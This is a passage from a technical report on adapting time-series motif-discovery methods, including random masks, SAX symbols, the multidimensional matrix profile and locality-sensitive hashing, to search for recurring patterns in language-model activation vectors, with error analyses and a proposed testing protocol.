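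Chiu and colleagues give a formula for the number of collisions to expect by chance. With N words, and counting only pairs with at most e mismatches, it is

E = (N(N − 1)/2) × Σⱼ (1 − j/w)ᵗ × C(w, j) × ((a − 1)/a)ʲ × (1/a)ʷ⁻ʲ

where j runs from 0 to e and C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions from w. They describe E as the average number of hits on one entry of the collision matrix for each mask. The factor N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, however, so E is a total for the whole matrix. With N = 1,001, e = 4 and the settings above, it comes to 6.3 per mask, and a single mask can raise a cell by at most one. The value for one cell is the sum without that factor.

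Two other features of the formula affect any threshold based on it. The term (1 − j/w)ᵗ allows a mask to choose the same position twice, which raises the expected count per cell after 100 masks from 0.39 to 0.91 if the sum includes every possible number of mismatches. Stopping the sum at four mismatches lowers the expected count to 0.0013, about 300 times too low, because most accidental collisions come from words that differ in more places. A cell with a single accidental hit would then appear hundreds of times above chance.

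### The 2003 experiments

In the main test, Chiu and colleagues planted two motifs, with two occurrences each, in a random walk of 1,128 points. The occurrences were noisy and visibly different. They used windows of 128 steps, words of 16 symbols, an alphabet of four and 100 masks. They did not report the mask size. A plot of all cells with at least ten times the expected count clearly showed both motifs. Each appeared as a short diagonal smear, because windows that start one step later in both places also match.

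The plot also showed two pairs that nobody had planted, with counts at most a quarter as high. The windows in each pair did resemble each other. A random walk moves slowly, so neighbouring segments tend to have similar symbols, and its windows have fewer distinct shapes than the formula assumes. Both pairs passed the ten-times threshold, which suggests that the threshold is not a reliable test of significance for smooth data.

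The algorithm worked with a range of settings. It recovered part of each planted motif with much shorter windows and the whole motif with windows of up to at least 150 steps. Word length and alphabet size had little effect. To test the algorithm on noisy data, Chiu and colleagues added random noise to the whole series and kept doubling it until a planted motif no longer had the highest count. They plot the highest tolerable noise level but give no number for it. At twice that level, the planted motifs no longer held the top two places, and at four times that level, they were usually still among the top four or five.

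For the timing test, Chiu, Keogh and Lonardi lengthened the random walk by 1,000 points at a time, up to about 5,000. They compared an unoptimised version of their program with a highly optimised brute-force search. The brute-force running time grew with the square of the length, while their program's grew roughly in proportion to the length. Both programs returned the same top three motifs in every run.

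That agreement is good evidence that the masks lose few strong motifs in short random walks. The speed comparison is less relevant now, because the brute-force program computed each distance separately, while methods like Yeh's reuse calculations along diagonals.

Chiu and colleagues also tried recordings without planted motifs. In an industrial dataset with many spikes, they let the distance ignore three points per window and found a motif in which one occurrence has a spike and the other doesn't. A brute-force search confirmed that it was the best match under this distance. In an astronomical series of 29,000 points, a search with windows of 128 steps found only single peaks and valleys, and more complex shapes appeared only at 256 steps.

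### How many masks

In *Dot Plots for Time Series Analysis*, Yankov, Keogh and colleagues later found that about ten masks are usually enough to show the structure of a series. For words of 16 symbols and masks of seven positions, Buhler and Tompa's formula requires 132 masks with three mismatches and 3,599 with five. Yankov and colleagues estimated that three mismatches require only 15 masks, and a plot with 15 showed the same patterns as one with 132.

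The two estimates differ because they are for different problems. The figure of 132 is for two occurrences that each differ from an unseen original in exactly three places, and both must match the original at all seven masked positions. One occurrence does so with probability 0.15, and both do with probability 0.0225, so it takes 132 masks to reach a 95% chance that both match under at least one mask. The same calculation gives 3,599 masks for five differences.

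A motif search compares two windows directly, with no hidden original. If their words differ in three places, they collide with probability 0.15 under each mask, so 19 masks give a 95% chance of at least one collision. Yankov and colleagues chose the number of masks so that pairs with at most three mismatches have clearly higher collision counts than other pairs. With 15 masks, a pair with exactly three mismatches has a 9% chance of never colliding, so 15 is enough for a plot but a little low for a search that should miss nothing.

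The positions the masks use also matter. In *A Uniform Projection Method for Motif Discovery in DNA Sequences*, Raphael, Liu and Varghese choose masks that together cover the positions about equally, and report better results than with purely random masks.

Another way to set the parameters is to learn them from similar data. Yankov, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Detecting Time Series Motifs Under Uniform Scaling*, did this with brain recordings from people with epilepsy. They looked for patterns that recur at slightly different speeds, which ordinary Euclidean distance can miss even when one copy is only 5% longer. For each of three datasets, they used 50 recordings to choose the settings and 50 others for testing. The search found the best motif in 90%, 100% and 92% of the test recordings, in 2% to 3% of the time brute force took. The best settings varied considerably between datasets.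 One needed 45 masks of six positions in a seven-symbol word, and another 35 masks of five positions in a ten-symbol word.

### Unequal symbols

The calculations above assume that all symbols are equally likely. If they aren't, Lonardi, Lin and colleagues (2007) explain in *Efficient Discovery of Unusual Patterns in Time Series*, some words are common only because they contain a common symbol. They took 10,000 windows from 64 datasets and found that the normalised values were close to normally distributed. They had planned to learn the breakpoints from each dataset, but kept the fixed breakpoints because the learned distributions were so close to normal.

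However, SAX applies its breakpoints to segment averages, and averaging changes the distribution. Butler and Kazakov (2012), in *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization*, measured the standard deviation of the averages for several series that started with a standard deviation of one:

| Series | 2 points per segment | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random values | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
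| Sine wave | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heart rate after a seizure | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Pound–dollar exchange rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If neighbouring values are unrelated, they partly cancel when averaged, so most averages fall close to zero and the outer symbols become rare. With the 2003 experiment's 128 steps and 16 segments, averages of independent random values have a standard deviation of 0.35, and about 94% of them fall between −0.67 and 0.67. Two unrelated words then match at a given position 45% of the time instead of 25%, so in 100 masks of four positions they collide about four times instead of 0.4.

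Butler and Kazakov fix this by rescaling the averages to a standard deviation of one before choosing symbols. In the heart-rate series, with ten points per segment and five symbols, the symbol frequencies had differed from equal frequencies by a total of 153 percentage points, out of a possible 160. Rescaling reduced this total to eight. MINDIST must then be multiplied by the original standard deviation of the averages to remain a lower bound. Shrinking the breakpoints instead has the same effect and needs no correction to MINDIST.

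Learned breakpoints can also handle distributions that aren't normal, but they need to suit the purpose. *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction* (Bountrogiannis, Tzagkarakis and Tsakalides, 2021) drops the assumptions that the distribution is normal and that symbols are equally likely. Its methods are intended for compression, indexing and anomaly detection. Hashing with masks still benefits from equally frequent symbols because they keep the buckets small.

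In Buhler and Tompa's tests, unequal letter frequencies made planted motifs harder to find. When C and G made up 35% of the background instead of 50%, the score for 14-letter sequences with four errors fell below 0.1. In every failure at 35% or less, the program had found another set of 20 stretches that agreed at least as well as the planted ones. The method was working correctly, but the unequal frequencies allowed equally good motifs to arise by chance.

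### One channel of activations at a time

An activation vector has thousands of channels, and the 2003 algorithm accepts only one. The simplest way to apply it is to search a single channel. This should preferably be one coordinate of the reduced vectors, because most of the original coordinates vary too little to identify a passage. The coordinate can come from a principal component or from one row of a Gaussian projection.

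If the motif definition uses plain distances, step 1 should standardise the channel once over the whole collection of texts instead of rescaling each window separately. MINDIST multiplied by the channel's standard deviation σ is then a lower bound on the distance in that channel. For a principal component, it is also a lower bound on the full-space distance, but usually a weak one, because a single component rarely accounts for much of that distance.

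Averaging also loses more of the distance between windows for tokens than for sensor readings. If the differences between two windows are independent from token to token, averaging m tokens into w segments keeps only a fraction w/m of the squared distance, or half for windows of 32 tokens with 16 segments. Using one symbol per token avoids this loss but makes the words longer.

When successive windows produce the same word, as they often do in smooth recordings, the program can store it once. Chiu and colleagues report that this, together with leaving out nearly straight windows, reduced the number of words for a Space Shuttle recording to 22% of the length of the series. Storing repeated words once mostly does not help with activations, because when values change a lot from one token to the next, almost every window has a new word.

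A long text also needs larger masks. With four positions and four symbols there are only 256 buckets, so a million windows put about 3,900 words into each, and a single mask produces 2×10⁹ collisions. If the symbols were independent, about 19% of all pairs would collide at least once in 100 masks of this size, however long the text. The collision matrix would therefore grow with the square of the text's length, whereas Chiu and colleagues expected it to be extremely sparse, with a size proportional to the length of the series. Buhler and Tompa avoid this by making the mask large enough that an average bucket contains less than one unrelated word. For a million words and four symbols, this requires ten positions.

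Larger masks miss more true pairs. If two words of 16 symbols agree in 12 places, a mask of ten positions has only a 0.8% chance of matching them, and it takes 362 masks to have a 95% chance of finding them. If the words agree in only nine places, no mask of ten positions can match them.

The two words of a fairly good motif typically agree in nine places. Suppose two windows are 0.4 times as far apart as unrelated windows typically are, the channel's values are normally distributed, and the differences are spread evenly over tokens and channels. The windows then have a correlation of 0.84 in the channel. With four equally likely symbols, their words have the same symbol at a given position 58% of the time. The words agree in fewer than ten places 54% of the time, and 362 masks find the pair in only 19% of cases.

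Searching more channels raises the chance of finding such a pair. If 20 channels behave independently, searching each one separately finds about 98% of these pairs, but also produces about 3.5×10⁹ accidental collisions. Checking these candidates in a reduced space of 64 dimensions, with windows of 32 tokens, takes about 7×10¹² multiplications, while comparing every pair in that space takes 3.2×10¹³.

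The saving is therefore a factor of four or five at best, and the candidates are scattered through memory, which slows the checks. For a million tokens, an exhaustive search of the reduced space is simpler and has a more predictable error. Masks become more attractive for longer texts, where the number of pairs grows faster than the number of collisions, provided that the masks grow too. (A multichannel version by Minnen and colleagues draws random channels instead of random positions, according to Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri (2025), in *MOMENTI*, whose own method uses hashing with a guaranteed chance of finding the closest pairs.)

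### SAE features as symbols

SAE features seem to make breakpoints unnecessary, because an SAE already describes each token by a list of active features. There are at least three ways to turn that list into symbols.

One way to turn activations into symbols is to follow a single feature and write "1" where it is active and "0" elsewhere. If the feature is active at 1% of tokens, two unrelated positions have the same symbol 98% of the time, nearly always because both are "0". A mask of four positions then matches unrelated windows 92% of the time, so the collision matrix is almost useless.

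Another option is to treat the whole set of active features as one symbol. *Mining Heterogeneous Multivariate Time-Series for Learning Meaningful Patterns* takes a similar approach to home health monitoring data. Each time step holds one symbol for every measured channel, and the collision matrix counts matches between sequences of these combined symbols. This works less well for a token with 64 active features. If each feature independently has a 95% chance of staying active in the second occurrence, all 64 stay active only about 4% of the time, so most matches would probably come from repeated wording.

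The most practical choice is the strongest feature at each token. It is unlikely to drop out of the code after a small change, although two strong features can swap places. The alphabet now has thousands of symbols, so masks of one or two positions may be enough, depending on how unequal the feature frequencies are. With 16,384 equally common features, a mask of two positions would match about 2,000 of the 5×10¹¹ pairs of windows in a million tokens. If one feature were strongest at 30% of tokens, that feature alone would produce about 4×10⁹ matches. Excluding features that dominate everywhere and choosing the strongest of the rest would reduce this number.

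MINDIST cannot be computed for these words because it relies on the order of the symbols and the gaps between breakpoints, and features have neither. Candidate pairs can only be checked by comparing their reduced or full activation vectors.

### Symbols that depend on one another

The chance calculations also assume that the symbols in a word are independent, which is not true of activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) relates the autocorrelation of a transformer's activations to how often the same latent features appear at two positions. If activations are sums of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, the part of the autocorrelation that comes from shared directions measures how often features coincide beyond chance. Correlated activations therefore suggest that feature symbols repeat within a passage, which agrees with the persistence of feature signals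 measured in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*.

Dependence between symbols has a small effect on the average number of accidental collisions and a large one on the highest counts. Suppose each symbol lasts for four segments, so that a 16-symbol word contains only four independent choices from an alphabet of four. With 100 masks of four positions, unrelated words collide 2.5 times on average instead of 0.4. But the share of unrelated pairs that agree in at least 12 places rises from 0.004% to 5%. A million windows would then contain 2.5×10¹⁰ such pairs instead of 19 million, too many to check individually in the full space.

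Symbol frequencies can also drift over the course of a text, because activation statistics change with position, as Lubana and colleagues found. Breakpoints that make all symbols equally common near the start of a document may make some too common later, so windows from late positions would collide with one another more often even if they have nothing else in common. Fitting separate breakpoints to each range of positions would even out the frequencies. But the same value would then receive different symbols at different positions, so the program would have to compute MINDIST from the edges of both intervals instead of using a single lookup table.

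## Keeping the channels separate or merging them

A program can merge all the channels before searching, or keep them separate and look for the channels in which two windows match. Merging takes less computation, but it can hide a motif that occupies only a few channels, because the other channels contribute most of the distance between two windows.

Suppose every channel has variance one and its values are normal and independent from token to token. Two unrelated windows of 32 tokens then have an average squared distance of 64 in each channel, with a standard deviation of 16. If two windows match exactly in one channel and are unrelated in the others, their total is only 64 lower than that of a typical unrelated pair:

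| Channels | Squared distance, unrelated pair | Squared distance, match in one channel | Unrelated pairs closer than the matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 64 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 576 | 512 | 9% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 4,032 | 31% |
| 4,096 | 262,144 | 262,080 | 48% |

A million tokens give 5×10¹¹ pairs of windows, so even 0.03% of them is more than 100 million. A single unrelated channel is then enough to hide the match.

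Motifs that use more channels are easier to detect, because the contributions of unrelated channels partly average out. In this model, a pair has to match in about 112 of 4,096 channels, or about 3%, to stand out among 5×10¹¹ other pairs. With 64 channels, it has to match in 14, or 22%. Real activation channels are correlated, so they average out less and the required share is larger.

Yeh found the same effect in much shorter recordings. A motif occupied two channels, and the others were random walks. Adding one random walk usually didn't harm the search, although it did in the three-channel example described earlier. In 100 trials with eight random walks, searching all ten channels did about as well as chance.

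### Merging the channels first

The most drastic way to merge channels is to keep only the first principal component. In *Discovery of Time-Series Motif from Multi-Dimensional Data Based on MDL Principle*, Tanaka, Iwamoto and Uehara (2005) did this with motion-capture recordings of up to 63 channels. They then converted each short window of the component into a SAX word and gave each distinct word its own symbol, which turned the recording into a string.

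They chose a motif from this string using the minimum description length principle, which selects the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. For example, writing M for ABBB shortens CABBBABBBAA to CMMAA, though the description must also include what M stands for. *Discover Motifs in Multi Dimensional Time-Series Using the Principal Component Analysis*, an earlier version of the work, explains that using this principle removes the need to know the motif's length in advance.

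On a recording with 63 channels and 3,600 steps, the search took 7.43 seconds with the reduction and about 468 seconds without it. Tanaka and colleagues assume that a motif in the first component is also a motif in the original data, because this component retains more information than any other.

That assumption fails if the component mostly reflects channels unrelated to the motif. Yeh says even a few irrelevant channels can make the method fail, and Ceccarello and colleagues make the same criticism. Yeh's evidence is indirect, however. He tested a search over all channels and treated its accuracy as an upper limit for every method that uses all of them. That limit may not apply to principal components, which give little weight to irrelevant channels that vary little.

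Ceccarello and colleagues ran a version of the method on three recordings with 5 to 32 channels. The distances of the motifs it returned were within 20% of the correct ones on average, which is better than the criticism suggests. But it was slower than an exact search on all three recordings, and took 1.5 hours on one that the exact search finished in 84 seconds.

The first component is a particularly poor choice for activations. In many middle layers it mostly reflects massive activations, so the search would mainly find first tokens and punctuation marks.

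*Sketching Multidimensional Time Series for Fast Discord Mining* (Yeh, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) merges channels into several groups instead of one. The method normalises each channel, then assigns it at random to one of k groups and gives it a random sign. The signed channels in each group are summed into a single series. With 10,000 channels, the method uses k = √10,000 = 100 groups of about 100 channels each, and searches each group separately.

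They were looking for discords, which are the opposite of motifs. A discord is the window whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, and it often marks an anomaly. In tests on 10,000 random walks, the sketch made the search 50 times faster. In almost every trial, the window it found was among the top 0.01% by distance to the nearest neighbour. The speedup was smaller on real data, ranging from about 3 times for 51 sensors and actuators in a water treatment plant to 13 times for about 1,000 categories of merchants.

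The guarantee also concerns discords only. If a window of m steps in one of d channels is farther than

m·d^(1/4)/√δ

from its nearest neighbour, the sketch detects it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Yeh and colleagues describe this bound as fairly crude. For windows of 100 steps, 10,000 channels and δ = 0.1, it requires a distance of about 3,160, but two z-normalised windows of 100 steps can never be more than 20 apart. A second bound, for recordings that repeat a regular pattern with little noise, requires a much smaller distance. The experiments are stronger evidence than the first bound.

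Neither the bounds nor the experiments apply to motifs. An unusual window can differ so much from its nearest neighbour that the difference is still detectable after the other channels in its group add noise, but a match can only remove its own channel's contribution to the distance. If two windows match exactly in one channel of a group of 100 and are unrelated in the other 99, the squared distance between the summed windows is on average only 1% smaller than between unrelated windows. For windows of 100 independent steps, squared distances between unrelated pairs vary by about 14%, so the match can't be detected.

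The proof shows that the summed values of two matching windows have equal expectations over the random choice of groups and signs. But the search uses only one such choice, in which the two sums can be far apart. Yeh and colleagues mention a related problem. If every window has one good match, but the matches occur at different times in different channels, the summed series can make these windows look like anomalies.

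The sketch is more useful if the occurrences of a motif have to be close in the full space. Adding the squared distances from all k groups gives the full squared distance on average, because the random signs cancel the cross-terms. For one pair of tokens, the relative variance is at most 2/k if the signs are independent, the same bound as for a Gaussian matrix. The sketch needs d additions or subtractions per token, while a Gaussian matrix needs k × d multiplications.

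Grouping coordinates can occasionally produce larger errors. If two tokens differ almost entirely in two coordinates, and the two differences are equal in magnitude, both coordinates fall into the same group with probability 1/k, or 1.6% for k = 64. The reduced squared distance is then about zero or about twice the true value. Every pair of tokens uses the same grouping, so a bad random grouping can affect the whole search.

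### Letting the search choose the channels

Minnen, Isbell and colleagues (2007), in *Detecting Subdimensional Motifs*, extended coordinate masks to motifs that use only some channels. An earlier multichannel version had joined the masked words of all channels, so two windows collided only if every channel agreed. Minnen and colleagues instead add one to the pair's count for each channel that agrees. (Ceccarello and colleagues describe the algorithm as drawing random channels, but in Minnen and colleagues' own account the masks select positions in each word.)

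The program then determines which channels belong to a promising pair of windows. For each channel, it estimates how far apart random windows usually are, and keeps the channel if the promising pair is closer together than 80% of random pairs.

Minnen and colleagues tested a new algorithm that chooses which channels to use on wrist-sensor recordings of six dumbbell exercises, with six channels and about 144 repetitions of each exercise. Its accuracy was about 80%, counting false detections as errors. Two versions that used all channels scored 74.2% and 91.7%, so choosing channels does not necessarily help when every channel is relevant. When they added one channel of increasingly strong noise, the accuracy of both all-channel versions fell quickly, while the new algorithm's hardly changed. With several noise channels, its accuracy also fell, but more slowly than the others'. They believe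 it found accidental patterns in the noise, which become more likely with each added channel.

The multidimensional matrix profile, which Yeh, Kavantzas and Keogh introduced in *Matrix Profile VI* (2017), gives an exact way to choose the q channels in which two windows match best. For each pair of windows, the program computes a z-normalised distance in every channel, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and averages the first q to get the pair's distance. One pass over the data gives this distance for every q, without trying every subset of channels. The program can also record which channels it used, and these can differ from pair to pair.

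The best motif for a small number of channels need not be part of the best motif for a larger number. Suppose two pairs have these distances in three channels:

| Pair | Distances | Best channel | Average of best two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

X is the best motif in one or two channels, and Y is the best in three.

Yeh gives an example from 38 channels of motion capture, recorded while a man boxed for 40 seconds. The closest pair over all 38 channels matched an uppercut with a blocking or dodging movement. The closest pair in three channels, which covered two joints of the right arm and one of the left leg, matched a cross with the cross in a one-two combination. In a song recorded as 32 frequency bands, the search over all bands found the chorus, while the search over two bands found the drum pattern in the two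 lowest.

The user can choose q by plotting the distance of the best motif against q and looking for a sudden rise, which suggests that the next channel does not belong to the motif. Yeh also automates the choice by picking the q with the shortest description length, measured in bits. The program stores one window in full and the other as its differences from the first, which take few bits in channels where the windows match. With a motif planted in four channels, this method almost always found the right motif even among 256 irrelevant random walks, averaged over 40 trials. The search over all channels failed in most cases.

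A user can also force the search to include or exclude particular channels. This would be a simple way to exclude coordinates with massive activations. Choosing channels in advance by their correlation is less reliable. In Yeh's example, the two channels that shared a motif had a correlation of about −0.005, and nearly half of all pairs of independent random walks would have a higher correlation.

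### Random hashing

Ceccarello and Gamper's search compares only windows whose rounded dot products with random vectors agree. This is an example of locality-sensitive hashing, and MOMENTI, by Ceccarello and colleagues, extends it to several channels. Each hash function assigns every window a whole number, and close windows get the same number more often than distant ones:

h(x) = ⌊(a·x + b)/r⌋

where x is the list of m values in the window, a is a list of m random normal numbers, b is a random offset between 0 and r, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It projects the window onto a random line and divides the line into intervals of width r. If two windows have projections of 7.2 and 8.9 and r is 4, they get the same hash with b = 1, because 8.2/4 and 9.9/4 both round down to 2. With b = 3.5, the results are 2 and 3.

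For two windows at distance D, the gap between the projections is normal with standard deviation D. A gap g smaller than r leaves both projections in the same interval with probability 1 − g/r, since the offset is random. Averaging over all gaps gives the probability of a collision:

p(D) = 1 − 2Φ(−r/D) − (2D/(√(2π)r))(1 − exp(−r²/(2D²)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

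One hash separates close pairs from distant ones poorly, so the program concatenates K hashes and requires all of them to agree, which happens with probability p(D)ᴷ. It repeats this L times with new random numbers, so that a pair collides at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(D)ᴷ)ᴸ. If T is the typical distance between unrelated windows and r = T, then:

| Distance | One hash agrees | All K = 8 agree | At least one collision in L = 200 repetitions |
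|---|---|---|---|
| T | 37% | 0.03% | 7% |
| 0.4T | 68% | 4.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.2T | 84% | 25% | almost 100% |

The best K and L depend on the distance of the motif, which nobody knows in advance. Ceccarello and Gamper's program starts with long hashes and computes the true distance of every pair that collides. After each repetition, it takes the farthest of the pairs it is keeping and calculates the probability that a pair at least as close would have escaped so far. If this is at most δ, the search stops. If all L repetitions are not enough, the program drops the last hash from each list and starts again with K − 1. After j repetitions with i hashes, where i is less than K, the probability of having missed a pair at distance D is

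(1 − p(D)ⁱ)ʲ × (1 − p(D)ⁱ⁺¹)ᴸ⁻ʲ

The second factor comes from the longer hashes in the repetitions that the program has not yet redone.

Ceccarello and Gamper's program found the closest pair in a seismic recording of a billion points in about 12 minutes, computing only 26,000 of the 5×10¹⁷ possible distances. They estimate that computing the matrix profile on a graphics processor would take about a month. With δ = 0.01, their program returned the exact motifs in every test. In the same comparison, the algorithm of Chiu and colleagues returned pairs two to nine times as far apart as the true motif, even with its best settings and ten masks.

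The speed of the hashing search depends on how much closer together the motif pair is than other pairs. In a freezer's power readings, the average pair was 24 times as far apart as the closest pair, but only eight times as far apart as the tenth-closest. The hashing search found the first four motifs sooner than an exact search on a graphics processor, and the rest later.

MOMENTI hashes every channel separately. To find motifs in q channels, it computes the distance only for pairs that collide in at least q channels during the same repetition. If D is now the largest distance among the motif's q channels, the pair collides in all of them with probability at least p(D)^(iq), where i is the number of hashes. The stopping rule is the same as before, except that p(D)^q replaces p(D).

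Ceccarello and colleagues compared it with a fast exact implementation of the multidimensional matrix profile, using K = 8, L = 200 and δ = 0.01:

| Recording | Steps | Channels | Channels in motif | Exact search | MOMENTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin potentials | 2,500 | 8 | 8 | 3.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Song | 14,859 | 32 | 4 | 84 s | 8.1 s |
| Weather | 100,057 | 8 | 2 | 1,036 s | 33 s |
| Whale calls | 450,001 | 32 | 6 | 2.7 days (estimate) | 2.2 h |
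| Earthquake | 6,440,998 | 32 | 4 | 7.2 days (estimate) | 3.6 h |

The estimated running times for the exact search are inconsistent. The earthquake recording is 14 times as long as the whale recording and has the same number of channels, so an exact search should take about 200 times as long, but the estimate is only 2.7 times as long. In the completed runs, which are more reliable, MOMENTI was between 7 and 31 times faster than the exact search. The exact search also finds the motifs for every number of channels at once. MOMENTI took at most about 1.6 times as long to do this as to find the motifs for a single number of channels.

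Recall met its target of 1 − δ at every setting from δ = 0.05 to 0.4. For δ up to 0.2, the distances of the returned motifs were within 3% of the correct ones on average. Recall also stayed at 1 when Ceccarello and colleagues added between 4 and 256 random-walk channels to four of the recordings. This last result is unsurprising, because extra channels cannot stop a pair from colliding in the channels where it matches. They can only add accidental collisions, which slow the search, but the paper gives no running times for this test.

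### From dozens of channels to thousands

None of these methods has been tested for motifs with as many channels as a language model has. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 in each layer. The largest experiments had 63 channels for the single component, 260 for the multidimensional matrix profile and 288 for MOMENTI, and most of the channels in the last two were artificial random walks. The sketch handled 10,000 channels, but only for discords.

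With thousands of channels, unrelated windows match in some of them by chance. In the model from the beginning of this section, the average squared distance per channel is 64. For a typical unrelated pair, the average is about 40 in the 4 closest-matching of 32 channels, and about 29 in the 32 closest-matching of 4,096. The windows of a motif that appears in only a few channels therefore have to match much more closely to be convincing.

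Chance matches also weaken the two methods that count collisions. Minnen and colleagues' test for relevant channels would accept 20% of unrelated channels, or about 800 of 4,096. For MOMENTI, suppose a motif occupies four channels, and in each of them its windows are a tenth of the typical distance apart. With r equal to that typical distance and K = 8, about 64 repetitions give a 99% chance of finding the motif. Among a million tokens, each repetition produces about 240 accidental candidates with 32 channels, but 2.7×10¹⁰ with 4,096 channels, or 5% of all pairs. Longer hashes would produce fewer accidental candidates but require more repetitions.

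Memory is also an obstacle. MOMENTI's reported memory use on the longest recordings is equivalent to 10 to 22 bytes per window and channel. At that rate, a million tokens with 4,096 channels would need 40 to 90 GB, compared with 8.2 GB for the activation vectors. The exact implementation of the multidimensional matrix profile used more memory than MOMENTI on every recording in the comparison. It also has to sort 4,096 distances for each of the 5×10¹¹ pairs of windows, which takes about 12 times as many operations as adding them.

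A more basic problem is that a model's channels are partly arbitrary. Suppose two activation vectors differ by (0, 2), so they match exactly in the first channel. If we rotate the coordinate axes by 45 degrees, the difference becomes (1.41, 1.41) and the vectors match in neither channel, although the distance between them is still 2.

In a model with RMSNorm, we can move the learned gains into the weights that follow, rotate the activation vectors between layers, and adjust every weight matrix that reads or writes them. The model then gives the same outputs for every text, because a rotation does not change the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. However, a motif that occupied three channels before the rotation may occupy all 4,096 afterwards. Massive activations show that training does not treat all coordinates alike, but a meaningful direction need not lie along any one of them. The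 units inside an MLP are a better place to look for motifs in a few channels, because each unit passes through its own nonlinear function and rotating them would change the output.

A researcher who claims that a motif uses certain channels should therefore name the basis, such as the model's own coordinates, principal components or SAE features. The researcher has to choose this basis before any random projection, because each projected coordinate mixes all the original ones. In a sparse basis, the search also has to ignore inactive features. With 131,072 features and 64 active per token, any two windows of 32 tokens match exactly in at least 126,976 features because those features are inactive in both.

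None of this matters if a motif is a pair of windows that are close in the full space, because a rotation doesn't change the distance between them. Random projection can then merge the channels, and Ceccarello and Gamper's hashing search can be applied to the whole window at once. The program joins the window's 32 reduced vectors, of 64 numbers each, into one list of 2,048 numbers and hashes it. The search also works with plain distances, so the windows don't need to be z-normalised.

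Hashing saves computation only if the motif is close enough. For a million tokens, with K = 16 and r = T, finding a motif at 0.2T with 99% probability takes about 72 repetitions. Computing the hashes takes about 2.4×10¹² multiplications, compared with 3.2×10¹³ for comparing every pair in the reduced space. A motif at 0.4T takes about 2,080 repetitions and 6.8×10¹³ multiplications, which is more than comparing every pair. Ceccarello and Gamper compute fewer hashes by combining short ones in different ways, but this makes the repetitions dependent, so the search needs more repetitions. In their recordings, even the tenth-closest motifs were at most an eighth of the average distance between pairs, compared with two-fifths for a motif at 0.4T.

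## Testing for lost and invented motifs

The error rates worked out so far rest on assumptions, such as normally distributed activations or independent symbols, that may not hold for a particular model and set of texts. A researcher can measure the errors directly by comparing the reduced search with an exact one, planting known motifs, and searching data that contain none. These tests come from time-series mining, neuroscience and the study of neural networks, but the protocol combining them is a proposal, as no published work seems to apply them together to activation vectors.

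Before the first search, the researcher should write down the layer, the preparation, the window length m, the threshold R, the exclusion zone, the values of k and the random seeds, and set some texts aside for the final test, so that someone else can audit the result. Schreiber and Schmitz warn in *Surrogate time series* that tuning a measure on the data it will test, even informally, invalidates the test.

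### Comparison with an exact search

An exact search of a small sample takes little time. At a width of 4,096, comparing the 2×10⁸ pairs of windows in 20,000 tokens requires about 8×10¹¹ multiplications, which take 82 seconds at 10¹⁰ per second. A sample of 100,000 tokens takes about 34 minutes.

The exact search lists every pair of windows within distance R. The researcher then repeats the search after each reduction, doubling k from 8 to 512, and plots recall and precision against k. The sample should exclude the texts used to fit PCA or train the SAE. Neighbouring windows match in runs along a diagonal, so each run should count as one match. With only 20 true matches, a recall of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.07, so a sample with a hundred or more true matches is better.

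Reductions shrink distances by different amounts, so using the same threshold for all of them is unfair. In *Rare Time Series Motif Discovery from Unbounded Streams*, Begum and Keogh treat the distances between true pairs and between unrelated pairs as two overlapping distributions. They fix the rate of false matches and find the share of true pairs that the search misses at that rate.

For example, suppose that distances between true pairs and distances between unrelated pairs are both normally distributed, and measure them in units of T, the typical distance between unrelated windows. True pairs have a mean distance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and unrelated pairs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the search allows one false match per million unrelated pairs, the threshold is 0.52 and the search misses 0.6% of true pairs. If a reduction keeps the means but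 widens the standard deviations to 0.07 and 0.12, the same rate of false matches requires a threshold of 0.43, and the search misses 34% of true pairs. With an exact search, the researcher can use the measured distances instead of assuming a normal distribution.

Precision may be different on a longer text, even though the rate of false matches per pair should stay the same. A rate of one in a hundred million pairs gives two false matches in 20,000 tokens and 5,000 in a million. True pairs also increase 2,500-fold if the same motifs recur throughout the collection, but only 50-fold if each document repeats its own phrases. Begum and Keogh point out that an endless stream of patternless data must eventually produce a match below any distance threshold.

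Scoring pairs also gives frequent motifs a lot of weight, because a motif with 20 occurrences contributes 190 pairs. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues score groups of windows instead. They assign each returned group to at most one true group, choosing the assignment that matches the most windows. In one of their examples, the true groups contain 7 and 5 windows, and the search returns groups of 5, 7 and 3. The best assignment matches 5 windows in one true group and 4 in the other, so recall is 9/12, or 0.75. Precision is 9/15, or 0.6, and rises to 0.75 if the user ignores the returned group that is not assigned to a true group.

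### Planting motifs in real activations

Comparison with the exact search shows how many motifs a reduction loses, and planted motifs help to show why. Chiu and colleagues planted motifs in a random walk. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues argue that such tests are often too easy, because the search only has to tell random data from non-random data. Tests on activations should therefore use real text as the background.

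The researcher copies the activation vectors from a real window, adds a difference of known size, and substitutes the result for a stretch of another document's activations. With R = T/2, differences of 0.1T to 0.4T create true motifs, and differences of 0.6T or more create decoys that the search should reject. With a hundred planted pairs at each size, the standard error of the fraction found is at most five percentage points.

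A planted pair whose difference lies in high-variance directions tests whether PCA loses motifs, because the pair keeps its full distance while unrelated pairs move closer together. If PCA keeps half the variance and the program doubles all squared distances to compensate, the planted pair's squared distance rises from 0.16T² to 0.32T². This exceeds the squared threshold of 0.25T², so the program misses the motif.

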